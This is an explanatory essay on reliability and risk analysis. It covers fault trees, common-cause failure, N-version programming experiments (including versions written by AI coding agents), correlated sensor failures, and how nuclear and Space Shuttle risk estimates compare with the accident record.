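The events at the bottom of the tree are basic events, which the analyst does not break down. This tree stops at whole computers, but it could go on to circuit boards and solder joints. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a text for the staff of the US nuclear regulator, advises analysts who want a probability to stop at parts for which they can get failure data. The analyst also chooses the system's outer boundary, for example whether to include the depot that charges the shuttle's batteries. The handbook warns that a decision based on a grossly wrong model will be grossly wrong too.

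### From the tree to a number

Suppose that each computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of failing when the shuttle needs to brake, and the power supply has a 1 in a million chance (10⁻⁶). If we work up the tree from the bottom, each branch has a probability of about 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two branches gives 1.02 × 10⁻⁸, which is about a hundred times too low because the single power supply, P, appears in both branches and multiplying counts it twice.

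To avoid this mistake, analysts first find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. If we write "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, the tree becomes

(A + P)(B + P) = AB + AP + PB + PP.

PP is the same event as P. AP and PB add nothing, because P is enough on its own. That leaves AB + P, so the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {P}.

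If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. For {A, B} that is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, and for {P} it is 10⁻⁶. Adding the two gives 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the occasions on which both cut sets occur. Here the excess is 10⁻¹⁴, which is negligible. The approximation is good when the events are rare but poor when they are common. For example, if two independent cut sets have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the sum is 0.7, but the chance that at least one occurs is 0.58.

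The power supply accounts for 99 per cent of the total. If the company replaced both computers with models ten times as reliable, the total would fall only from 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0001 × 10⁻⁶. If it gave each computer its own power supply of the same quality, the probability would fall to 1.02 × 10⁻⁸, the figure that was wrong for the original design. An aircraft designer would have to make some such change anyway, because aviation rules forbid any single failure that causes a catastrophe, and a cut set with one member is such a failure.

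### Common-cause failure

The figure of 1.02 × 10⁻⁸ depends on multiplying the two computers' failure probabilities, which is correct only if one computer's failure does not make the other's more likely. But both computers may sit in the same hot cabinet, come from the same faulty batch or receive the same wrong setting from the same technician. When one shared cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail, the result is called a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

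Analysts can add a shared cause to the tree as a basic event if they have thought of it, as with the power supply. For the rest, they often make a general allowance called the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of each part's failures that the other parts share. If each computer fails with probability Q, the shared part is βQ and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. The probability that both computers fail is then approximately

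βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 10⁻⁴ and β = 5 per cent, this is 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Full independence would give 10⁻⁸, so an apparently modest allowance has made the pair 500 times more likely to fail. The effect on the whole shuttle depends on the design:

| Design | Computer failures | Probability of not braking, per demand |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, one supply | | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
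| Two computers, one shared supply | All independent | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two computers, one shared supply | 5% shared | 6.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two computers, two supplies | All independent | 1.02 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two computers, two supplies | 5% shared | 5.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three computers, three supplies | 5% shared | 5.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two computers, each ten times as reliable, two supplies | 5% shared | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

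Adding a third computer gains almost nothing here, because in this simple model a shared cause disables every copy. However many computers are added, the set's failure probability cannot fall below β times that of a single computer, which is one-twentieth when β is 5 per cent. (Analysts have more elaborate models for sets of three or more, in which some causes disable only two.) Making each computer ten times less likely to fail makes the pair only ten times less likely to fail, whereas it would make the pair a hundred times less likely to fail if the failures were independent.

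For the pair's failure probability to approach 10⁻⁸, β would have to be about as small as Q. No more than one in 10,000 of a computer's failures could be shared by both computers, and confirming that from experience would require examining tens of thousands of failures. In practice, engineers estimate β from past failures of similar equipment or by scoring the design against a checklist. The calculated probability therefore depends more on a judgement about independence than on the measured quality of the parts.

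That judgement is easier to defend for hardware. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent if the parts have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from the environment. They add that even then nobody can prove or test the assumption.

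### Separately written software

For software, the shared cause is often easy to see. As the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis put it, copying software also copies its dormant faults. Both of the shuttle's computers run the same program, which can overlook one of two people who step out together. That mistake has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per demand, which is 5 per cent of each computer's failure probability of 10⁻⁴, so it is enough on its own to produce the β in the table.

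Avizienis was the leading advocate of a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the program separately from the same specification. The versions all run at once, and the system compares their outputs and uses the majority result. Advocates hope that different people will make different mistakes.

Butler and Finelli show how much the calculated failure probability depends on whether versions fail independently. Suppose three versions run once a second, each fails on one run in a million, and the system fails if at least two versions fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ per run, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is close to what aviation needs. Without independence, Butler and Finelli say, the hourly figure could be anything from 0 to about 10⁻². The upper end is nearer 5 × 10⁻³, since each system failure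 requires at least two version failures. Knowing each version's reliability very accurately would not narrow this range.

### The experiment of 1986

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to take up to 100 radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a given circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

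Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1 per cent.

They could use each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same case if the failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, puts the expected number at 127. The actual number was 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of those cases, but four failed on 242 cases and eight failed on two cases.

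Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Every program also had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle between two of them, measured at the third, is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes, as all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

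Avizienis and several former students objected that the experiment had used a casual programming process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They added that in their main counterexample, the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Faults that look unrelated can still make two programs fail on the same input. The strongest part of the reply is a later NASA experiment with 20 versions, which also rejected independence, using a process close to the critics' own and with one of those critics on its team.

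Knight and Leveson's original conclusion applied only to one problem and to programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they did not say that extra versions were useless.

### Why independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

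Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a job, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program then fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

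The first term is the probability that the pair would fail if the two failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. A variance can't be negative, so the actual probability is at least as high as the first term, and it equals the first term only if every input is equally hard.

The extra term can easily dominate. Suppose one in a thousand of the shuttle's braking demands is hard, perhaps because someone steps out from behind a van, and a tenth of all possible programs fail on it, while none fail on the other 999. A single program then fails with probability 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on a demand with probability 10⁻⁸, but the true probability is 0.001 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. If one program has failed, the demand must have been hard, so the other has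 a one-in-ten chance of failing as well. This is a β of 10 per cent, even though neither team copied from the other.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a less extreme case, with assumed values of θ and an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Voting among five versions reduced the failure probability about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. Getting below 10⁻⁹ took 17 versions, where five would have been enough under independence. Voting can do harm on inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, because adding versions makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

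### Useful, though not independent

Defenders of diversity mostly accept this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write in *Modelling software design diversity* that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they know of. In the 1986 data, a single version failed on about 700 cases in a million and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*.

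If the programs failed independently, the 127 expected coincidences would be spread over 351 possible pairs of programs, or about 0.36 per pair. Any three programs contain three pairs, so independence would predict about 1.1 failures in a million cases, an improvement of more than 600-fold. Voting was well worth using, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

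The improvement is also hard to predict. In the NASA experiment, it ranged from twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. Individual systems also varied around the average, and some of the three-version systems from 1986 were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions. An engineer therefore can't tell from these results how reliable a particular system is. Littlewood and colleagues state that two versions with a failure probability of 10⁻³ each do not make a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and that the reliability of the whole system has to be measured.

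It is less clear whether several versions are worth the money. Hatton's *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) concludes that parallel versions of ordinary quality are significantly better than one excellent version. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports Lui Sha's opposite finding that a fixed budget almost always buys more reliability if developers spend it all on one version. Hatton's argument requires that the benefit of voting stays the same or grows as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues found signs of this in the 1986 data and signs of the reverse in NASA's data, so neither side has established a general rule.

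Aircraft makers have also disagreed. Airbus put different programs into the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340, although its case for certification did not rely on them. Boeing decided against this for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing's concern was reasonable, because every version built from a wrong requirement will be wrong in the same way. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

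A more promising approach is to make the versions different on purpose. If the two teams use methods A and B, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the probability that both programs fail is E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, both programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This extension, by Littlewood and Miller, is the best theoretical argument for diversity. But engineers can't use it to identify which pairs of methods have this property, and requiring the teams to use different programming languages may not be enough.

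### Versions written by AI

Language models have made extra versions inexpensive to produce, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from several companies and asked them to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further cases.

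Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Within each of the three languages, the number of shared failures was exactly 419, which suggests that the programmers kept making the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have calculated the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in line, the circle through all three is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

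Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence for N-version programming, but more than half of the original average came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting was very effective against the bad program's errors, which the others did not share, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. It was much less effective against the mistake that many of the programs shared.

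In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. For groups of three programs, voting delivered 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Asking the model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, and a safety system depends on its backup most in unusual conditions like these.

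Several of the twelve models were small or already old. Newer ones would solve more of the problems, but their remaining failures wouldn't necessarily be independent. In the study, programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, although the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

### Sensors in the same fog

The shuttle's tree assumed that the sensors had detected the obstacle. Without that assumption, the tree needs another branch, in which both the cameras and the laser scanner (lidar) miss a person. The probabilities of these two misses can't simply be multiplied, even though the sensors work differently, because both rely on light, which fog scatters. Fog can make both fail, like a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

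Some invented figures show the effect. In clear weather, the cameras and the lidar each miss one person in 10,000. In fog, which is present for 1 per cent of braking demands, each misses one in ten. Both therefore miss the same person about once in 100 demands in fog, and about once in 10,000 demands over all weather. Averaged over all weather, each sensor misses about 1.1 people in 1,000, and multiplying these averages gives a joint failure rate of about one in 800,000, which is some 80 times too low.

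Radar uses much longer wavelengths than light, and fog hardly affects it. Suppose the company adds a radar that misses one person in 1,000 in any weather. The benefit depends on how the computers combine the sensors:

| Sensors and rule for braking | Missed in clear weather | Missed in fog | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar, either can trigger braking | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Cameras, lidar and radar, any one can trigger braking | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
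| Cameras, lidar and radar, two must agree | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

The radar makes the system a thousand times less likely to miss a person if any one sensor can trigger the brakes. It helps very little if two sensors must agree, because when fog blinds the other two, the radar can't trigger the brakes alone. Designers still have a reason to require agreement, because a shuttle that brakes hard whenever one sensor reports an obstacle will sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and a standing passenger may fall and break a hip.

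The radar helps because it has difficulty in different conditions from the other sensors, which is the purposeful kind of diversity in Littlewood and Miller's theory. Engineers call it functional diversity when the channels also use different inputs and work on different principles. Even with this diversity, wet snow can cover all the sensors on the front of a vehicle at once, and a person lying in the road may be hard for all of them to recognise.

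### Neural networks with the same blind spots

Different sensors also provide much less protection if one neural network interprets all their data, because a mistake in that network is then a common-cause failure. A company could train a second network, but if both are trained on the same labelled images, their training data will have the same gaps, such as too few people in wheelchairs at night, even if training starts from different random numbers. Separate companies may use different images but still share public data, network designs and ideas about what to label.

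The low figure that Nogueira and colleagues found for programs from a single model supports the same conclusion. But they studied code, and two networks that recognise pedestrians could overlap more or less than those programs did.

The overlap can be measured directly. Suppose engineers run two networks on recordings containing a million labelled pedestrians, and each network misses 1,000 of them. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same pedestrian about once. If they both miss the same 100, then 10 per cent of each network's misses are shared, and β in the fault tree is 0.1. The engineers can also look at those 100 pictures to find out what the people in them have in common.

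This works only while the shared failures are frequent enough to observe. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of continuous testing has about an 8 per cent chance of revealing a shared failure. Engineers who saw none and assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

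## Causes left out of the calculation, and the record of accidents

The probability calculated from a fault tree covers only the causes that analysts included. If they missed one, the result is too low by whatever that cause would have added, even if every failure rate in the tree is right.

To measure this gap, we need systems whose accident frequency engineers calculated long ago and which have had accidents since. Nuclear reactors are the best example, and the Space Shuttle is another.

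### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The calculation for a whole plant, called a probabilistic risk assessment, combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from a disturbance and branches at each safety system, according to whether that system works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and the operators then fail to restore cooling another way one time in 10. That sequence damages the core once in a million reactor-years. Analysts use fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

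Modern assessments are very large. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which covers more than 200 initiating events, including a solar storm, and has 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. The paper adds that nobody can prove mathematically that such a set of accident sequences is complete.

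The first full-scale assessment had a political purpose. Officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a blog post by Tom Wellock, the historian of the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff directed the project, which took three years and cost $3 million. Their final report of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The executive summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data allowed, and critics attacked it so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outsiders under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study.

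Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had raised the figure by giving no credit for operators who improvise, as operators had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and by often choosing cautious values out of regulatory habit. The team had also treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed accident sequences, which would make the figure too low. The reviewers were certain only that the uncertainty was larger than the factor of five the study gave.

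### What the reviewers meant by complete

Lewis and colleagues thought it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. They thought analysts needed instead to show with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk. They defined a significant omission as one that would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

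This is a more useful standard than a complete list, because a team can miss a thousand sequences and still meet it if they are all rare enough. But it requires a rough idea of the missing sequences' combined risk, and the group disagreed about that. Some members argued that nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the risk in the three years since the study. They also expected warning signs of any important missing sequence to have begun appearing after several hundred reactor-years of operation, and none had, with the possible exception of the Browns Ferry fire. They concluded that unidentified sequences might multiply the calculated risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method to a nuclear plant well enough to be highly confident that the frequency of core melts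 was far below what experience had already ruled out.

The operating record in 1978 was too short to show whether the calculated frequency of core melts was right. If the true frequency had been ten times the calculated one, or one melt in 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of getting through 400 reactor-years without a melt would still have been 82 per cent. The optimists therefore depended on the absence of warning signs, and on their own ability to recognise such signs.

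The group nevertheless called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more to set research priorities, test existing rules and evaluate new designs. Where data were poor, analysts could still map the accident sequences without assigning them numbers. The group also complained that the NRC had neglected the study's most useful result, that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a great deal to the risk.

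The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and told its staff to be cautious with the technique. Two months later, in March 1979, a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's historian, the accident restored the study's credibility, because the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator errors as important contributors. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the accident became a core melt mainly because of poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which the study had not considered. These accounts can both be true, since Rasmussen's team had included this kind of accident in its analysis but left out a cause that made it more likely.

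Some of the gaps in WASH-1400 were whole categories of accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), notes that WASH-1400 contained only a cursory analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, and that analysts developed detailed fire models later. Standard assessments covered only reactors at full power until around 1990, when a French study found that a reactor at low power or shut down could, under some conditions, be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power.

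### Eight damaged reactors

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared the calculations with what had happened by the end of 2012. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and Raju counts eight with core damage:

- Saint-Laurent A-1 in France (1969), where 50 kilograms of fuel melted
- Three Mile Island 2 (1979)
- Saint-Laurent A-2 (1980), where the fuel in one channel melted
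- Chernobyl 4 in Soviet Ukraine (1986)
- Greifswald 5 in East Germany (1989), soon after it entered service
- Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 in Japan (2011)

Eight in 15,247 reactor-years is a rate of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in about 1,900 reactor-years. The manufacturers of three newer designs calculated rates of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ for the French EPR, 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for the American AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. The observed rate is between 700 and 5,000 times higher.

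Fukushima shows how wrong a calculation can be when it treats failures with a shared cause as independent. The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled all but one. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. Nobody relied on this figure, which is only an illustration, but the calculation contains the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of two computers that share a power supply. The tsunami also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. One of its four outside power lines survived, and Wheatley and colleagues credit outstanding work by the operators with preventing core damage.

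The number of accidents depends on what counts as core damage. Siu and colleagues define it as fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material, if it escaped, could significantly affect public health. Other definitions range from the first loss of cooling water around the fuel to large-scale melting. Wheatley and colleagues mention a common threshold of 1 per cent of the core melted, which in a power reactor is much more than 50 kilograms. Their own count is five accidents. Benjamin and colleagues count the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami caused them all. Siu and colleagues also cite a longer list by Thomas Cochran, which includes some early experimental reactors.

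| Count by | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | about 15,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,080 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The choice of definition changes the rate by a factor of four, so it cannot explain a gap of 700 or more.

### Raju's test

Raju wanted to know how confidently the record rules out the calculated figures. The simple version of the test assumes that every reactor has the same constant accident rate, λ, and that accidents are independent. The probability of n accidents in T reactor-years is then

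(λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

Raju starts by treating all values of λ as equally likely and uses Bayes' theorem to update this belief with the observed number of accidents. Adding up the updated probabilities for all rates no higher than the calculated rate, λ₀, gives the probability that the true rate is as low as the manufacturer says. When λ₀T is small, this is approximately

(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λ₀T is 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ × 15,247 ≈ 0.011. If every reactor in the world had matched the accident rate calculated for the EPR, we would have expected about 0.01 accidents by 2012, but there were eight. The formula gives 0.011⁹ / 9!, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

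Reactors may have become safer, so Raju also tried a version in which the accident rate falls steadily as the industry gains experience. In this version, the probability for the EPR rises to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻¹¹ if Fukushima counts as one accident. Raju concludes that the calculations are almost certainly wrong for both new and old reactors.

That conclusion depends heavily on Raju's assumption that the accident rate could have fallen by a factor of 50 at most over the whole period. Today's rate can then be as low as 7 × 10⁻⁷ only if the rate was never above 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and eight accidents would still be almost impossible at that level. The EPR's manufacturer is in effect claiming an improvement of several hundredfold or more over the early reactors. Because Raju's model excludes such an improvement from the start, its result is not evidence against one.

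### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues object that a worldwide accident rate ignores differences between reactors in cooling systems, backup power, operating rules and exposure to earthquakes and floods. Within the United States alone, calculated accident frequencies differ by more than a factor of ten. American plants also changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, so a rate that includes that accident describes plants that no longer exist in that form.

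This is a strong objection to comparing the accident record with the figures calculated for new designs. None of the reactors for which the three figures were calculated was running by the end of 2012, so all eight accidents happened in other reactors. Saint-Laurent A-1 was a gas-cooled reactor of the 1960s, and we can learn little from its failure about the cooling system of an EPR.

It is fairer to compare old calculations with old reactors. WASH-1400 calculated a rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, which is four times the calculated rate. Two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, and the rate for that period was ten times the calculated one. Raju's count for the whole period also gives a factor of about ten. Even this comparison is loose, because WASH-1400 covered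 American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Still, it suggests that the early calculation was too low by a factor of roughly four to ten, rather than a thousand.

American reactors alone have had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues estimate that the true rate is probably between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Recent calculations for American plants average about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within that range. The American record is therefore compatible with the calculations, but also with a rate ten times higher.

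The argument about lessons learned also has a weakness. Repairs should be counted for the causes they remove, but if we exclude every accident whose cause has since been repaired, any industry's record will eventually look perfect. The changes made after Three Mile Island did not protect Fukushima from a tsunami. Including accidents with repaired causes overstates the danger from those causes, but it also gives the only available indication of how often unexpected causes arise.

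Missing causes also matter more as designs improve. Suppose unlisted causes damage a reactor core once in 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁵ per reactor-year) in both an old plant and a new one. If the old plant's calculated figure is 5 × 10⁻⁵, the true figure is 6 × 10⁻⁵, a modest error. If the new plant's calculated figure is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the true figure is 21 times that. Designers use the assessment to find and remove the largest listed causes, which lowers the calculated figure by a larger proportion than the true one. A good design may well reduce some unlisted causes too, for instance by needing no pumps or outside power in an emergency, but nobody can tell from the calculation by how much.

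Siu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The uncertainty ranges published with the older assessments typically span a factor of ten or more, but they generally reflect only uncertainty about the input numbers. Analysts typically do not quantify unknown causes. Siu and colleagues also accept that a large gap between the calculations and the accident record is a good reason to re-examine the models. Their own figures are not reassuring in absolute terms, since they imply a 5 per cent chance of core damage somewhere in the United States over ten years if the plants stay as they are.

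The objection that the record comes from different machines does not apply when the record and the calculation concern the same system. Raju mentions the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Boeing estimated before certification that a battery would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours.

### Near-accidents

Meltdowns are too rare to show whether reactors have improved, but near-accidents are common enough to count. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other had a one-in-100 chance of failing too, and the core would then have overheated, the event counts as a hundredth of an accident. Wheatley and colleagues added up such fractions for each region and divided by the years of operation. The results, in units of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, are:

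| Region | Reactor-years | From near-accidents (80% range) | Added by the major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 2.5 (1.4–3.6) | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | none |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | none listed separately |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 (0.7–2.1) | 12.1 (the two Fukushima plants) |
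| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.8 (3.0–6.1) | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The American figure since 1980 is very close to the average of 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the plants' own assessments. Wheatley and colleagues describe a hundredfold fall in the estimated American rate after Three Mile Island. Their averages for the periods before and since 1980 imply a fall of roughly 17-fold, which is still good evidence that the changes worked.

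It is weaker evidence that the calculated level is right, because the fractions come from the same kind of model. If a flood could disable both generators but the model omits floods, the fraction given to the event in the example is too small. The fractions for events outside the United States are cruder still, since Wheatley and colleagues derived them from each event's score on the international severity scale. They also cite an NRC finding that the agency's models had failed to capture 30 per cent of the significant American near-accidents between 2000 and 2010. This is a rare direct measurement of how often real events fall outside a mature model, though it doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the risk was missing.

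Near-accidents can fail to reveal a serious risk, as happened in Japan. Excluding events at the two Fukushima plants, the near-accidents recorded in Japan, South Korea and India imply about 0.4 damaged cores in 2,800 reactor-years, but a single tsunami damaged three cores within days.

### The first flights of the Space Shuttle

NASA could check its early estimates in a different way, because by the end of the Space Shuttle programme it had a detailed risk model and 30 years of flight experience, including the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used that model to calculate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at earlier stages, given its design at the time.

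Accounts of the result differ slightly. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight in 1981 as a one-in-12 chance of losing the vehicle and crew. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), which reposts a *Florida Today* article, puts the chance at one in nine for each of the first nine flights, one in ten for the next 16 and one in 90 by the end of the programme. According to the same article, managers in the early years had believed the chance was one in 100,000, and engineers about one in 100. Outside estimates also varied widely. In 1982 a consultancy judged the chance to be between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, while a 1983 analysis that relied more on data put it at about one in 35.

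The reconstruction may be somewhat too pessimistic. The first 24 flights all returned safely. The chance of that was only about 7 per cent if the risk per flight was one in nine and then one in ten, but 50 per cent if it was one in 35. The crews may have been lucky. In either case, the managers were wrong by a factor of thousands.

Hamlin found that the risk of flying the Space Shuttle barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the accidents. Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimated risk also rose by about 80 per cent, because more debris struck the vehicle after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank. NASA had made the change to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator.

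A longer list of hazards would not have prevented either accident, because engineers already knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam from the tank could damage the vehicle. They had underestimated how likely this was to be fatal. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the risk that a careful assessment just before the Challenger flight would have found, by replacing the reconstructed figures for booster failure and debris with the much lower ones from the end of the programme. The reconstructed risk was about five times their estimate, though that factor depends on their guess about what analysts in 1986 would have believed.

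For other rockets they used launch records. Across the rocket families they examined, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, against 7 per cent of all launches. They estimate that unknown and underestimated causes made the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets ten times as likely to fail as the known causes alone would have, and the American Atlas three times. The factor was about one for the Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

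### A branch for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose putting the missing causes into the fault tree. Under the top event, the analyst adds an OR gate with two inputs. One is the existing tree of known causes, with probability P_K, and the other is a single event called "unknown causes", with probability P_U. If the two are independent, the total probability of failure is

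P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

and therefore

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

If known causes give a probability of 0.1 and the total is 0.3, then P_U = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22. An ordinary assessment in effect sets P_U to zero, which assumes that the tree is complete. The new branch replaces that assumption with a number that people can question. Analysts can also add such branches lower in the tree to show which subsystems they think are most likely to have unidentified causes of failure.

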